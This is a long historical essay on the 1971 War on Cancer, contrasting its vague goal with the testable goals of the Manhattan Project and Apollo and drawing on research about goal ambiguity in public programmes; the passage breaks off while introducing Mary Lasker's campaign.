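# The 1971 War on Cancer and the Fate of Megaprojects with Ill-Defined Goals

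## Why it matters whether a programme can tell it is finished

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the expanded programme of cancer research that the United States government began in 1971. On 22 January, in his *State of the Union Address* (1971), President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". He said the time had come to apply the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" to the disease.

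Both of those efforts had a plain end. The bomb would explode or it would not, and the astronauts would walk on the Moon and come home or they would not. Nixon attached no such test to cancer, and no date either. The one exact figure in the passage is the sum of money, and even that was a first instalment, since he promised to ask later for "whatever additional funds can effectively be used". (Elsewhere in the same speech he proposed to cut the cabinet departments from twelve to eight, a goal that anyone able to count could check.)

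Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, giving the National Cancer Institute, the federal government's cancer research agency, unusual independence and special authority over its budget. People who know the programme well have disagreed ever since about how it turned out. Vincent DeVita, who directed the institute from 1980 to 1988, declared in 2005 that "every benchmark of the mandate has been hit", according to the institute's history page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. He pointed to generous support for basic research, clinical trials programmes, and rates of new cases and deaths that by his account had fallen every year since 1990. This evidence mixes things the programme paid for with changes in the nation's health, and a critic who counts only deaths could weigh the same facts differently. The historian Alex Wellerstein took a more moderate view in *We Don't Need Another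 Manhattan Project* (2013), writing that the programme looks like a failure because cancer is still a major killer, but that this is perhaps unfair, given how many cancers doctors can now treat. There is no serious argument of this kind over whether Apollo 11 reached the Moon.

Many people have since made comparisons like Nixon's. Wellerstein found that almost every week someone called for a new Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb), whether for AIDS, solar power, cybersecurity or nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. President Obama backed a cancer initiative that echoed Nixon's. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out the similarity and asked whether such large commitments have brought proportionate benefits. Since 2024 there have also been proposals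 for national programmes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, although there is no agreed test for AGI.

### The terms, and four questions

A *megaproject* is a very large, publicly funded programme with one declared national goal. Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, is the standard example. A *completion criterion* is an observation, agreed in advance, that would show the programme has met its goal. For Apollo, that was a crew returning safely from the Moon's surface before 1970.

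An *output* is what a programme makes, and an *outcome* is the change in the world that the output is supposed to bring about. The output of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, was the sequence, and the outcome people hoped for was better medicine. A programme can produce its output without achieving much of the intended outcome. Wellerstein judged that reaching the genome project's goal provided "arguably little tangible outcome" by itself, though the project left behind new tools and methods that others could use.

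A completion criterion is much easier to write for an output than for an outcome, but a programme against a disease can have one. For smallpox, the criterion was that no cases remained anywhere, and the World Health Assembly declared that it had been met in 1980. So the problem with the cancer goal cannot simply be that it concerned health.

When nobody can measure a goal directly, people use a *proxy measure*, a number that stands in for it, and money is a common one. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Does Science Policy Matter?*, the interested public treats changes in research budgets, including cancer budgets, as surrogates for progress towards the goal.

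*Goal ambiguity* is the extent to which people can interpret a stated goal differently, both in what it requires and in whether it has been met. "Conquering" cancer could mean curing every patient, preventing most cases, turning the disease into something people live with for decades, or cutting the death rate by half. These interpretations would call for different research and budgets, and would lead to different judgements about whether the programme had succeeded.

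Four questions bring out how much ambiguity a programme carries:

1. What observation would show that it is finished?
2. Who may make that judgement?
3. By what date?
4. What then happens to the money?

The four questions are less independent than they look. If a goal has no deadline, the programme can never be late, so nobody has an occasion to judge whether it has succeeded. If the only people entitled to judge are those who run the programme, or used to, outsiders will discount a favourable verdict, as they might discount DeVita's. Funding also depends on whether the programme can finish. If it cannot, there is no natural point at which its grants should stop, but if it does, it may lose its reason for existing. Nixon settled none of the four questions in his speech. He left the sum at whatever could "effectively be used", without saying what the money should be effective at.

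### Why the Moon landing does not carry over

In 1969, shortly before the launch of Apollo 11, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a group of poor black families to confront Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, over the cost of the flight. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* reports Paine's reply that the problem of poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play". He also told Abernathy that the flight might inspire the country to band together against its other troubles. Both ideas were common at the time, but they conflict, because if poverty is a harder kind of problem than a Moon landing, a successful landing is no evidence that the country can end poverty.

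The economist Richard Nelson's *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) is the best-known attempt to explain why a country that could land a man on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Nelson argued that the two tasks differ in kind, whereas the usual explanation was a shortage of will, money or good management. Everyone could agree on what a Moon landing was, and engineers already had most of the knowledge they needed to achieve one. For the problems of the ghetto, there was often no agreement on what a solution would look like, because the people affected wanted different things. Even where they agreed, as on wanting children to learn to read, nobody had a method that reliably worked. More money and firmer organisation do not supply agreement or knowledge, but they help once a country has both.

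Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, contrasted the great advances against killing and crippling diseases with the small progress in how schools educate children. He named global warming as a case where the world badly needs new technology and has found it hard to get.

Cancer fits this division awkwardly. Nelson uses medicine as his example of a field that makes progress, and since everyone wants to defeat cancer, the conflicts of interest are milder than in social policy. The main thing the country lacked in 1971 was knowledge. That was reason enough to doubt the comparison with Apollo, and the political scientist Logsdon (1970) had published the grounds for doubt a year before the speech. *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* set out four conditions for another undertaking like Apollo. Decision-makers must know with high probability that the objective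 is technologically feasible. Political debate must have gone on long enough to show who supports it and who opposes it. A dramatic occasion, such as a crisis, must create an opening. Leaders must have both the inclination and the political skill to use that opening.

For cancer, the condition that matters is feasibility. According to Logsdon, President Kennedy could get a reliable answer about feasibility in 1961 because his question was about engineering and the landing required no technological breakthroughs. If the goal had involved control over human behaviour, the answer would have been far less precise and the risk of failure far greater. Nixon invoked the atom and the Moon landing when he called for a cure for cancer, but he did not address whether a cure was feasible.

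Still, Logsdon was more hopeful than Nelson. He ruled out ending racial prejudice by the Apollo method, and he thought Vietnam had shown that the United States did not know how to get what it wanted from a war against insurgents. But he cited with approval the physicist Alvin Weinberg's list of problems open to a "technological fix", a technology that relieves a social problem without first changing how people behave. The list included poverty, air pollution and population control, and Logsdon added parts of health, education and housing. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Weinberg's model for such a fix was the Manhattan Project, which in his view had neutralised an enemy with a weapon and so bypassed diplomacy. Logsdon thought it was easy to find worthwhile objectives of this sort but hard to assemble political support for them. Nelson would have disputed that they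 were easy to find.

### When a technological fix works

In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, published three rules in *Nature* for predicting which problems a technological fix could solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarised the rules and the contrast at the centre of their argument, between vaccination, which has made great progress, and the teaching of reading, which has not.

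The technology itself must contain most of what produces the intended effect. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works even in an American health care system that Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional". How well a reading scheme works also depends on the teacher, the child, the home and the school.

People must also be able to assess the effects by fairly unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always met moral and practical opposition, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, so doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can coordinate without sharing a philosophy. No method of teaching reading has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century.

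Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The vaccine is one example. It arose more than two centuries ago from trial and folk wisdom rather than basic research, and it gave later scientists something to improve.

A demand for unambiguous criteria is close to a demand for a completion criterion, but not the same. Doctors can usually establish whether a given patient has survived, but that does not settle whether a national programme has conquered the disease. A field can have good tests for each treatment and still have no test for whether the whole programme is finished.

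The economists Isabel Almudi, Francisco Fatas-Villafranca and Julio Sanchez-Choliz concluded in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technological advance. A project that satisfies all three can still fail because of luck and novelty, while Alessandro Volta discovered the electric battery with no body of understanding to guide him and no standard core to improve on. The economists recommend the rules for screening out unpromising routes, but add that the experts an agency consults about a particular technology will often give vague and conflicting answers.

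A problem that doesn't meet Sarewitz and Nelson's rules may still be solved, but nobody should promise a date. ASU News quotes them as saying that agencies should describe research on such problems as "creating fundamental knowledge", with success possible only over the long term and a significant chance of failure.

### Vague goals in federal agencies

So far the argument rests on a few famous cases, which are easy to cherry-pick. Writers on bureaucracy had long claimed that public agencies have vaguer goals than businesses and suffer for it, but few had tested this. Two scholars of public administration, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey, tried to measure goal ambiguity across the American government.

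*Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) divides goal ambiguity into four dimensions and scores each separately. Mission comprehension ambiguity is how hard an agency's mission is to understand. Directive goal ambiguity is the leeway in turning the mission into instructions for action, and priority goal ambiguity is the leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first. Evaluative goal ambiguity is the leeway in judging whether the agency has reached its goals, and is the closest of the four to having no criterion for completion.

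Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, studied 115 federal agencies. They measured performance using a survey of federal employees conducted in 2000, which covered managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored worse on all four measures, and those with more priority ambiguity scored worse on managerial effectiveness.

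In *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, Rainey's student Chan Su Jung (2009) scored 767 individual programmes for ambiguity about the target, the time allowed and how to evaluate the result. Together, these scores come very close to measuring how unclear it is what would show that a programme is finished, and when. Greater ambiguity of each kind was associated with lower ratings from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. In a separate test on 97 agencies, each was also associated with a lower rate of goals achieved.

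These correlations could mislead in several ways. The survey results are employees' opinions of their own agencies, and staff in a muddled agency may rate everything about it poorly. The budget office's ratings included marks for planning, which a programme without clear targets or dates would probably lose whatever it achieved. Poor results may also lead to vague goals, since a programme that keeps missing its targets has a reason to word them more loosely.

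The most serious worry is that difficulty produces both vague goals and poor results. If Congress hands an agency a problem that nobody knows how to solve and that voters disagree about, the law will be vague and the results will be poor, and clearer wording would not have improved the results. Chun and Rainey found that ambiguity was related to the complexity of the policy problem and to competing demands on the agency. Their performance study included numerous control variables, but these help only as far as they capture difficulty, which is hard to measure.

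The older evidence is also thin. Jung reports that almost all the empirical studies before Chun and Rainey's failed to support the theory, and that surveys of managers found no significant difference in goal ambiguity between government and business. Besides, most federal agencies have standing duties, such as tax collection, that are not supposed to end. The studies make it more believable that vague goals do some harm, but they cannot show how much a vague goal harms a megaproject.

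### The case for leaving a goal vague

*A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews the good effects of vague goals as well as the bad. Vagueness also has a political defence. American government divides power among many groups, and a large programme has to unite people with different interests and keep them together for years. Logsdon called this exceedingly difficult and thought it was the real obstacle to new Apollos, rather than the choice of a goal. A vague goal makes it easier to hold such a coalition together, because each supporter can read into it the disease or line of research they care about. A bill to cure leukaemia might lose the support of people whose mothers had died of breast cancer, whereas a bill to conquer cancer would not.

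Apollo does not fit this defence well, since its goal was exact and its coalition held. But that goal came after more than three years of debate over space policy, and only a Soviet triumph ended the debate. Logsdon argued that without such a crisis, American politics usually produces only small adjustments.

The other defence is that planners can only write a target in terms of what they already know, so a programme that holds its scientists to one may miss the most important finding. Volta, for example, could not have applied for a grant to invent the battery. Logsdon's own history supports this point. Kennedy could name an exact goal in 1961 because engineers and scientists had spent several years on exploratory work, and the government had been funding research on general grounds since the Second World War. On this view, a programme should set a precise goal only at a late stage, and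 demanding one early would produce a false one.

This second defence seems right about research, but it does not excuse Nixon, who asked for open-ended work and likened it to two projects that had finished. A government can fund open-ended work and say that it is open-ended, as Sarewitz and Nelson recommend. Nixon could have requested the same $100 million to learn more about cancer, while saying that no cure was in sight and that there was a fair chance of disappointment. Congress might not have supported that request, and this is the best argument for vague goals.

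## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: two goals that could be tested

Nixon invoked two triumphs in 1971, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Congress had openly debated the Moon program, but hardly any of its members had known about the bomb project until it was over. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing to both houses and asked them to think hard before they paid for it, while President Roosevelt paid for the first work on the bomb out of secret wartime funds. Both projects, however, had a goal that an outsider could check.

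### A practical military weapon

According to Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer*, US Army General Leslie Groves, who had previously overseen construction of the Pentagon, took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and a month later the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a central laboratory to him. The laboratory opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, the next spring. In the first two weeks of April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures there to tell the newcomers what they had come to do. About 50 people attended, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the physicist Edward Condon wrote up the notes.

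*The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber and Condon, 1943) states in one sentence that the object of the project was "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb". The bomb's energy was to come from a chain reaction of fast neutrons in a material known to undergo fission, the splitting of heavy atoms.

A physicist could use nearly every word of that statement to rule something out. A practical weapon in 1943 was one that an aircraft could carry, whereas Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt had imagined a bomb so heavy that it might have to be delivered by ship. The words "fast neutron" excluded the slow-neutron chain reaction that physicists had achieved in Chicago four months earlier, because a bomb using slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of its material had split.

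The sentence also led, in a few steps, to a minimum weight of metal for each weapon. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it gives off neutrons that can split other atoms, but some neutrons escape through the surface first. The number produced depends on the volume of the lump, and the number escaping depends mostly on its surface area. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives eight times the material but only four times the surface area, so the reaction grows above a certain size and dies out below it, however well the engineers have built the bomb. The weight at that size is the critical mass, and the physicists' estimate of it gave the planners their minimum.

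That weight determined how much the Army had to build. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1 per cent heavier, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to sort atoms by their mass. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which roughly four-fifths was uranium-235. Producing it would have taken about seven tonnes of natural uranium even if the plants had wasted nothing, and they wasted a great deal.

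The other route was plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238. A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt it sustains for a day. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms, so a reactor at Hanford, Washington, designed for 250 megawatts, had to run for more than three weeks to make enough for one bomb.

The planners could therefore work out what plants to build from the bombs they wanted, though for a long time their figures were uncertain. Los Alamos kept revising its requirements for the plants as its estimates improved, and it still had to choose the heavy metal jacket around the core and the method of bringing the pieces together. But everyone knew they had to find out how much material a bomb needed, and the spending followed from that. Wellerstein estimates that around 80 per cent went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced the material, and 4 per cent to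 Los Alamos, where most of the famous scientists worked.

On 16 July 1945 the laboratory set off a plutonium device on a steel tower in the New Mexico desert, in the test called Trinity. The device was arguably not yet a practical military weapon, which was the goal stated in the *Primer*. The project met that goal in August, when American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on the 6th and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on the 9th.

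The Manhattan Project's exact goal did not make its cost easy to predict. When Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific administrator, won approval for the full effort in December 1942, he guessed that it would cost $400 million and called this "a serious figure". It cost about $2 billion. Because the goal never changed, officials could treat each increase as part of the cost of the same bomb, and because of wartime secrecy almost nobody outside the project could ask whether the bomb was worth five times the estimate.

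### What the bomb was for

The sentence in the *Primer* mentions a weapon but no enemy. The scientists who had lobbied for the project feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and they wanted an American one as a deterrent. But German officials had decided against a full programme in June 1942, according to the timeline in *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on the mistaken beliefs behind arms races. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity.

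So the reason for the project had lapsed before anyone could say the project had succeeded. Work continued, with Japan as the target. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project. They recalled that its purpose had been defence against the Nazis, and called for the United States to use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender. Wellerstein says people in power never took such proposals from the Chicago scientists seriously. He also argues, in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), that the government had by then put so much into the bomb that its senior planners could not even raise the question of stopping.

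People can use a completion criterion to check whether they have made the thing, but not to decide whether they still need it. Historians agree that the bomb worked but still argue about what it achieved. Wellerstein thinks the war was close to its end in any case, so in his account the main dispute is over the terms on which Japan would have surrendered without the bomb, and with what losses. The essay on mistaken races goes further and suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade for no good reason. That depends on a guess about what governments would have done without the project, which nobody can check.

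Los Alamos had achieved its purpose when Japan surrendered, but there was little planning for what came next. The Secretary of War had appointed a small committee to consider postwar arrangements only in May 1945, and Congress rejected the military-run arrangement the committee favoured. The laboratory's wartime managers kept it going until the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, when the official history by the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory ends. Wellerstein describes the American nuclear programme as languishing until the late 1940s, then growing to several times the size anyone had imagined during the war.

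### How the name became a metaphor

Wellerstein collected calls for a new Manhattan Project, and the people making them rarely mean any of this. They picture the government gathering all the experts on a subject, giving them almost unlimited money to follow every lead, and expecting results in three to five years. He complained that the name had become "a vague metaphor for scientific effort", which people in 2012 were applying even to fertiliser and autism.

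His main correction is that the project was a gamble. When the government began spending heavily on it in 1942 and 1943, success was unlikely, and the people in charge knew it. It seems a sure method now because it succeeded. He adds that publicly calling for a Manhattan Project makes little sense, since nobody publicly called for the original and Groves would have tried to censor anyone who did.

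Some of this is unfair to the people who use the phrase. Someone who wants a Manhattan Project for fertiliser can reasonably borrow one feature of the original without wanting secret towns. But they borrow the concentration of money and talent, which was the easy part to imitate, and leave out the specific goal in Serber's sentence. A physicist who knew that sentence could calculate how much metal a bomb needed, and from that how large a factory to build. There is no similar calculation to do for autism.

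### Kennedy looks for a contest

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy wanted a victory in space but had not yet decided which goal to pursue, and eight days later he sent a list of questions to his Vice President, Lyndon Johnson. Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon, or a rocket that took a man there and back. He also asked whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

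Neither the motive nor the idea of a landing was new. The White House's Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space (1960) had said in December that the most impelling reason for the effort was the international political situation. NASA's documentary history records that the engineer Bruce Lundin argued at a NASA committee meeting in May 1959 for making a crewed landing and return the agency's present goal. Keith Glennan, who ran NASA under President Eisenhower, thought in late 1960 that Apollo would cost about $15 billion, and he wanted to hear the reasons for going before spending the money.

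In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's Hugh Dryden answered Kennedy's list item by item. He saw no chance of beating the Soviets with a laboratory, because their flights had already shown that they could launch one. They had crashed a package into the Moon in 1959 and could land instruments there gently whenever they chose. The Americans might win a crewed flight around the Moon by 1966. They might also be first to land a man and bring him back, perhaps in 1967. This was the hardest item on the list, and it was attractive partly because its difficulty could cancel the Soviet lead. It needed a far bigger rocket and much other new technology, and Dryden doubted that the Soviets had much of a start on it.

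Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, passed on much the same advice, with a target of 1966 or 1967, but he described the aim as "leadership" in space. He argued that other nations would side with whichever power they thought was winning, and that they had come to judge this by dramatic feats in space. He even held that exploring the Moon was essential whether or not the Americans got there first. The program therefore had two aims from the beginning: a landing, which was an output anyone could check, and leadership, which was an outcome that depended on what people in other countries thought.

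The date for the Moon landing was set last. NASA first estimated 1967, and there is some evidence that officials chose that year because they expected a Soviet space spectacular for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. James Webb, NASA's administrator, had seen target dates in space flight slip. According to *The NASA Position*, a chapter on the decision, he suggested that the President instead promise a landing by the end of the decade, which gave NASA about two years of leeway.

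NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reprints the passage of Kennedy's 25 May 1961 speech to Congress in which he set four goals for space. The first was "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out. He also asked for $23 million more to speed up a nuclear rocket that might some day reach beyond the Moon, $50 million to hasten communications satellites, and $75 million towards a system of weather satellites at the earliest possible time. Only the landing had a condition for success and a deadline. Engineers tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground through the 1960s, and the government cancelled the work in 1973 before any of them had flown.

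### Three conditions

Kennedy's sentence set three tests. The crew had to land on the Moon, come back alive, and do both before 1970. Each test affected the engineers' work.

Apollo already existed in May 1961 as a plan to fly around the Moon, but after Kennedy's speech the goal was a landing. That required knowing what the surface was like. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him eighteen months later, "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon". NASA's leaders worried that the lander might topple over or sink. They therefore needed Surveyor, a robotic lander that could send back data in time to influence the design of the crewed one. To launch Surveyor they needed Centaur, a rocket stage that burned liquid hydrogen. Centaur had problems for years, and Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, thought that his people had underestimated the difficulty of a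 hydrogen engine by a factor of three.

Because the crew had to return, the lander needed an engine to take off from the Moon. Any fuel for the journey home that went down to the surface would also need more fuel to land it and lift it off. In 1962 NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous. The main spacecraft, with its heat shield and the fuel for the journey home, would stay in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander and came back up to join it. Wiesner opposed the plan. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers had preferred another method but accepted this one in June 1962 as the surest way to land within the decade. To bring the crew back safely, NASA also had to study the belt of radiation around Earth and the bursts of particles from the Sun, so that designers would know how much shielding to fit.

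The deadline mattered most in 1963, when George Mueller took over crewed spaceflight at NASA and reviewed the schedule. The historian Dwayne Day tells the story in NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. Mueller calculated that at its current pace the programme might not land anyone on the Moon until 1971. NASA had planned to test the stages of its new rockets one after another over many flights. Mueller switched to "all-up" testing, in which the first launch would carry every stage live, and cut the uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from six to three. NASA eventually flew two. He also cancelled the crewed flights of the smaller Saturn I.

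A landing in 1971 would have failed Kennedy's test, even though it would have been the same feat with the same machines, so Mueller accepted a risk that careful engineers had planned to avoid. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline, despite a delay of more than a year after the launch-pad fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. But the deadline could not speed up all of the work. According to Day, the lunar lander was not ready until the summer of 1969 because its designers had technical problems that they could not have solved faster with more money.

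### What it cost

Kennedy told Congress that the space programme would need $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the next five, on top of existing plans. These figures covered all four goals, but only for a period that ended well before the landing. Webb was more cautious and told Congress at the outset that the lunar programme would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion. By November 1962 he was promising to keep the cost under $20 billion, and a draft from the White House budget office put the cost up to 1967 at $16.4 billion.

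Apollo cost $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*. Including Project Gemini, the two-man flights that prepared for Apollo, and the robotic Moon probes, the total was $28 billion. NASA's official figure was $25.4 billion, which Dreier (2020) criticises in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* for giving little detail on how and when the money was spent. Apollo cost over 50% more than the budget office expected in 1962, though that estimate ended in 1967 and the final cost includes six landings. Apollo's cost was still within Webb's first range. Dryden had warned Kennedy that practically every NASA programme had grown to two or three times its first estimate, and Apollo's cost growth compared well with that and with the Manhattan Project's.

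### Kennedy and Webb disagree

On 21 November 1962 Kennedy called NASA's leaders to the Cabinet Room and secretly recorded the meeting. Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, wanted more than $400 million extra that year to keep the landing on schedule. Webb had refused to ask for it, and *Time* magazine had reported their quarrel. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy first tries to establish how much time the extra money would save. Holmes estimates about six months. Webb doubts that it would save much time, and Seamans warns that a crash programme that ran into trouble could take longer than a steady one.

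Kennedy asked Webb whether he thought the landing was NASA's top priority. "No, sir, I do not," Webb replied, saying it was one of several. Kennedy said it had to be the top priority and everything else could wait, because it was "in a sense a race" and coming second by six months would be very serious.

Webb gave several reasons for refusing to call the Moon landing NASA's first priority. Nobody yet knew whether people could function in weightlessness for long, and NASA would be politically exposed if it made that declaration and then failed. He would also lose the support of university scientists, on whom the country's future in space depended, because they thought understanding the space environment was more important. Apollo itself needed some of that science to succeed. He wanted the goal to be "preeminence in space".

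Kennedy answered that the country had been claiming pre-eminence for five years and "nobody believes it", because the Soviets had the big rocket and the first satellite. He brought up the huge particle accelerator at Stanford, which people told him made America first in the world, but he could not remember its name. He was willing to spend reasonable sums on learning about space, but other subjects mattered too, and "we need to find out about cancer and everything else". He thought spending on this scale made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets. "I'm not that interested in space," he said. According to Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*, he meant space science above all.

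Kennedy's case was strong. Pre-eminence exists largely in other people's opinion, and other people can judge a Moon landing far more easily than a count of satellites, on which the Americans were already well ahead. Webb also had a strong practical argument, that a landing depends on work that does not look like a landing. His worry about being seen to fail is less flattering, since an official who has to answer for a result has good reason to prefer a goal he cannot clearly miss.

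At Kennedy's request, Webb set out his views in a letter dated 30 November, which NASA has published. He wrote that the landing had the highest national priority but "will not by itself create the pre-eminent position we seek". The landing took three-quarters of NASA's budget, and Webb advised against cutting the rest to speed it up. Day concludes that Kennedy came to accept every major point. Kennedy added no money, and by the summer of 1963 he too was publicly calling for pre-eminence. According to NASA's commentary in a reprint of the letter, the phrase became the agency's watchword. It is less clear that Kennedy lost the argument, because the letter called the landing the highest priority and most of the money was already going to it.

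Kennedy later had doubts of his own. In September 1963 he told Webb that without some military use the landing would "look like a stunt" (JFK Library, 2011). That same month he proposed at the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together, as he had suggested privately to Nikita Khrushchev in 1961. The goal he gave Congress in 1961 included the testable part of his aim but not beating the Soviets. A joint landing would have met all three of its conditions while giving up the contest that had led him to choose them. Apollo 11 would also have met them if a Soviet crew had landed in 1968.

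### The four questions

| Question | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| What observation would show that it is finished? | A bomb explodes, and an aircraft can deliver one | A crew walks on the Moon and comes home alive |
| Who may make that judgement? | Anyone who sees the explosion | Anyone, including the Soviet government |
| By what date? | None, except that the war might end first | The end of the 1960s |
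| What then happens to the money? | Nobody had decided | Nobody had decided |

Neither goal gave much guidance on funding once it had been met. Los Alamos continued under a new owner with new tasks, while NASA's budget shrank after the landings. Kennedy had asked Congress for a commitment lasting many years but did not say what NASA should do afterwards.

This changes how I read the disagreement of November 1962. If NASA's goal was a landing, it would have no obvious reason to stay so large after succeeding, whereas pre-eminence would always give it more to do. In his letter, Webb was already looking ahead to research on nuclear and electric rockets for the 1970s. The official who runs a programme usually has the most to lose from a definite end point, but I do not think Webb's position was necessarily cynical, since a country may well want a space agency after its first Moon landing.

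### Clear goals or known science?

Both programmes may have succeeded because they began after the science was done, which also made clear goals possible. The usual explanation is that the clear goals themselves produced the results. German chemists discovered fission in 1938, and the Chicago chain reaction came months before Serber's lectures. The Moon landing drew on the years of exploratory work that Logsdon described. Webb wrote in his letter that Project Mercury, which put the first Americans in space, could not have moved so fast without years of earlier government research on heat shields, controls and life support.

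Apollo's success may also reflect how its goal was chosen. Kennedy asked which contests the country could win, and Dryden ruled out those it could not. A president who chooses goals this way will end up with clear goals that succeed, but their clarity need not be the reason they succeed.

Still, the science was only partly known. Serber's listeners knew that uranium-235 would fission, but they did not know how to build a bomb. In the summer of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos had to abandon their planned plutonium bomb, which used a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. Plutonium from the reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would have fizzled. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested this method at Trinity. NASA had similar surprises on a smaller scale. It planned for Mercury to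 take 18 to 24 months, but it took 39. From the start, though, both programmes had good reason to think their goals were possible, and a long list of engineering problems that different teams could work on at the same time.

Knowledge alone was not enough either. German physicists understood fission, but their government judged that a bomb would take three or four years and come too late to matter. The Soviet Union had better rockets than the United States in 1961 but, according to Day, had still not committed to a lunar landing at the end of 1962. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in their peak years, and the German and Soviet cases show that someone has to decide to spend the money. They do not show that the goal has to be exact, because neither government was pursuing a vague version of the same project on the same scale.

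Kennedy's speech offers a better comparison, since it set four goals for the same government on the same day. Weather and communications satellites had no defined endpoint but did well, because the technology already worked and the Weather Bureau and the telephone companies wanted the results. The nuclear rocket worked in ground tests but was cancelled because it had no mission. The Moon landing had no customer either, except Kennedy, who said in private that he was not that interested in space. But its goal was stated in one sentence with a deadline, and it kept its funding for eight years, through an assassination and a fatal fire. Four goals are too few to prove anything, and rivalry with the Soviets protected the landing but not the nuclear rocket. Still, the pattern suggests that an exact goal is most useful to a project that is possible, very expensive and of no immediate use to anyone.

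On this evidence, existing scientific knowledge mattered most to the success of both projects, and clear goals helped in narrower ways. They let experts judge in advance whether a project was feasible, helped managers such as Mueller decide what to give up, and made it obvious to everyone when the goal had been met. Clear goals would not have rescued a project whose scientists did not understand the problem, which was Nelson's point about the ghetto.

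Exact wording is also easy to mistake for knowledge. Anyone in 1961 could have written a sentence about cancer as precise as Kennedy's, including a date. But Webb got his date by adding two years to an engineers' estimate, and nobody studying cancer had such an estimate.

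## How "cure cancer by 1976" became the National Cancer Act

In 1970, nine years after Kennedy set a deadline for landing on the Moon, Congress adopted one for conquering cancer. Representative John Rooney of Brooklyn introduced a resolution in March that declared the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976", the bicentennial of American independence. The House adopted a slightly amended version on 15 July and the Senate on 28 August, with no votes against it in either chamber.

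A resolution of this kind expresses the opinion of Congress but is not binding. Still, this one called for whatever money the crusade might need, and Rooney was among the most feared budget cutters in the Capitol. Richard Rettig, in *A "Moon Shot" for Cancer?*, a chapter of his history *Cancer Crusade*, notes that no one in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called the target preposterous, and that the scientists kept quiet too. Everyone could benefit from the resolution without having to answer for it. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a set of statements by people who had made or run the programme, Vincent DeVita wrote that the hope of success by 1976 "was too optimistic, and everyone knew that". If he is right, that may be why nobody opposed the resolution.

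### Mary Lasker's campaign

The date had appeared in a newspaper advertisement three months before Rooney's resolution. Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist who had long worked through friendly legislators to get more money for medical research, was behind the advertisement. By 1969 her position had weakened. Her main Senate ally had retired, spending on cancer research was declining, and Nixon was in the White House.

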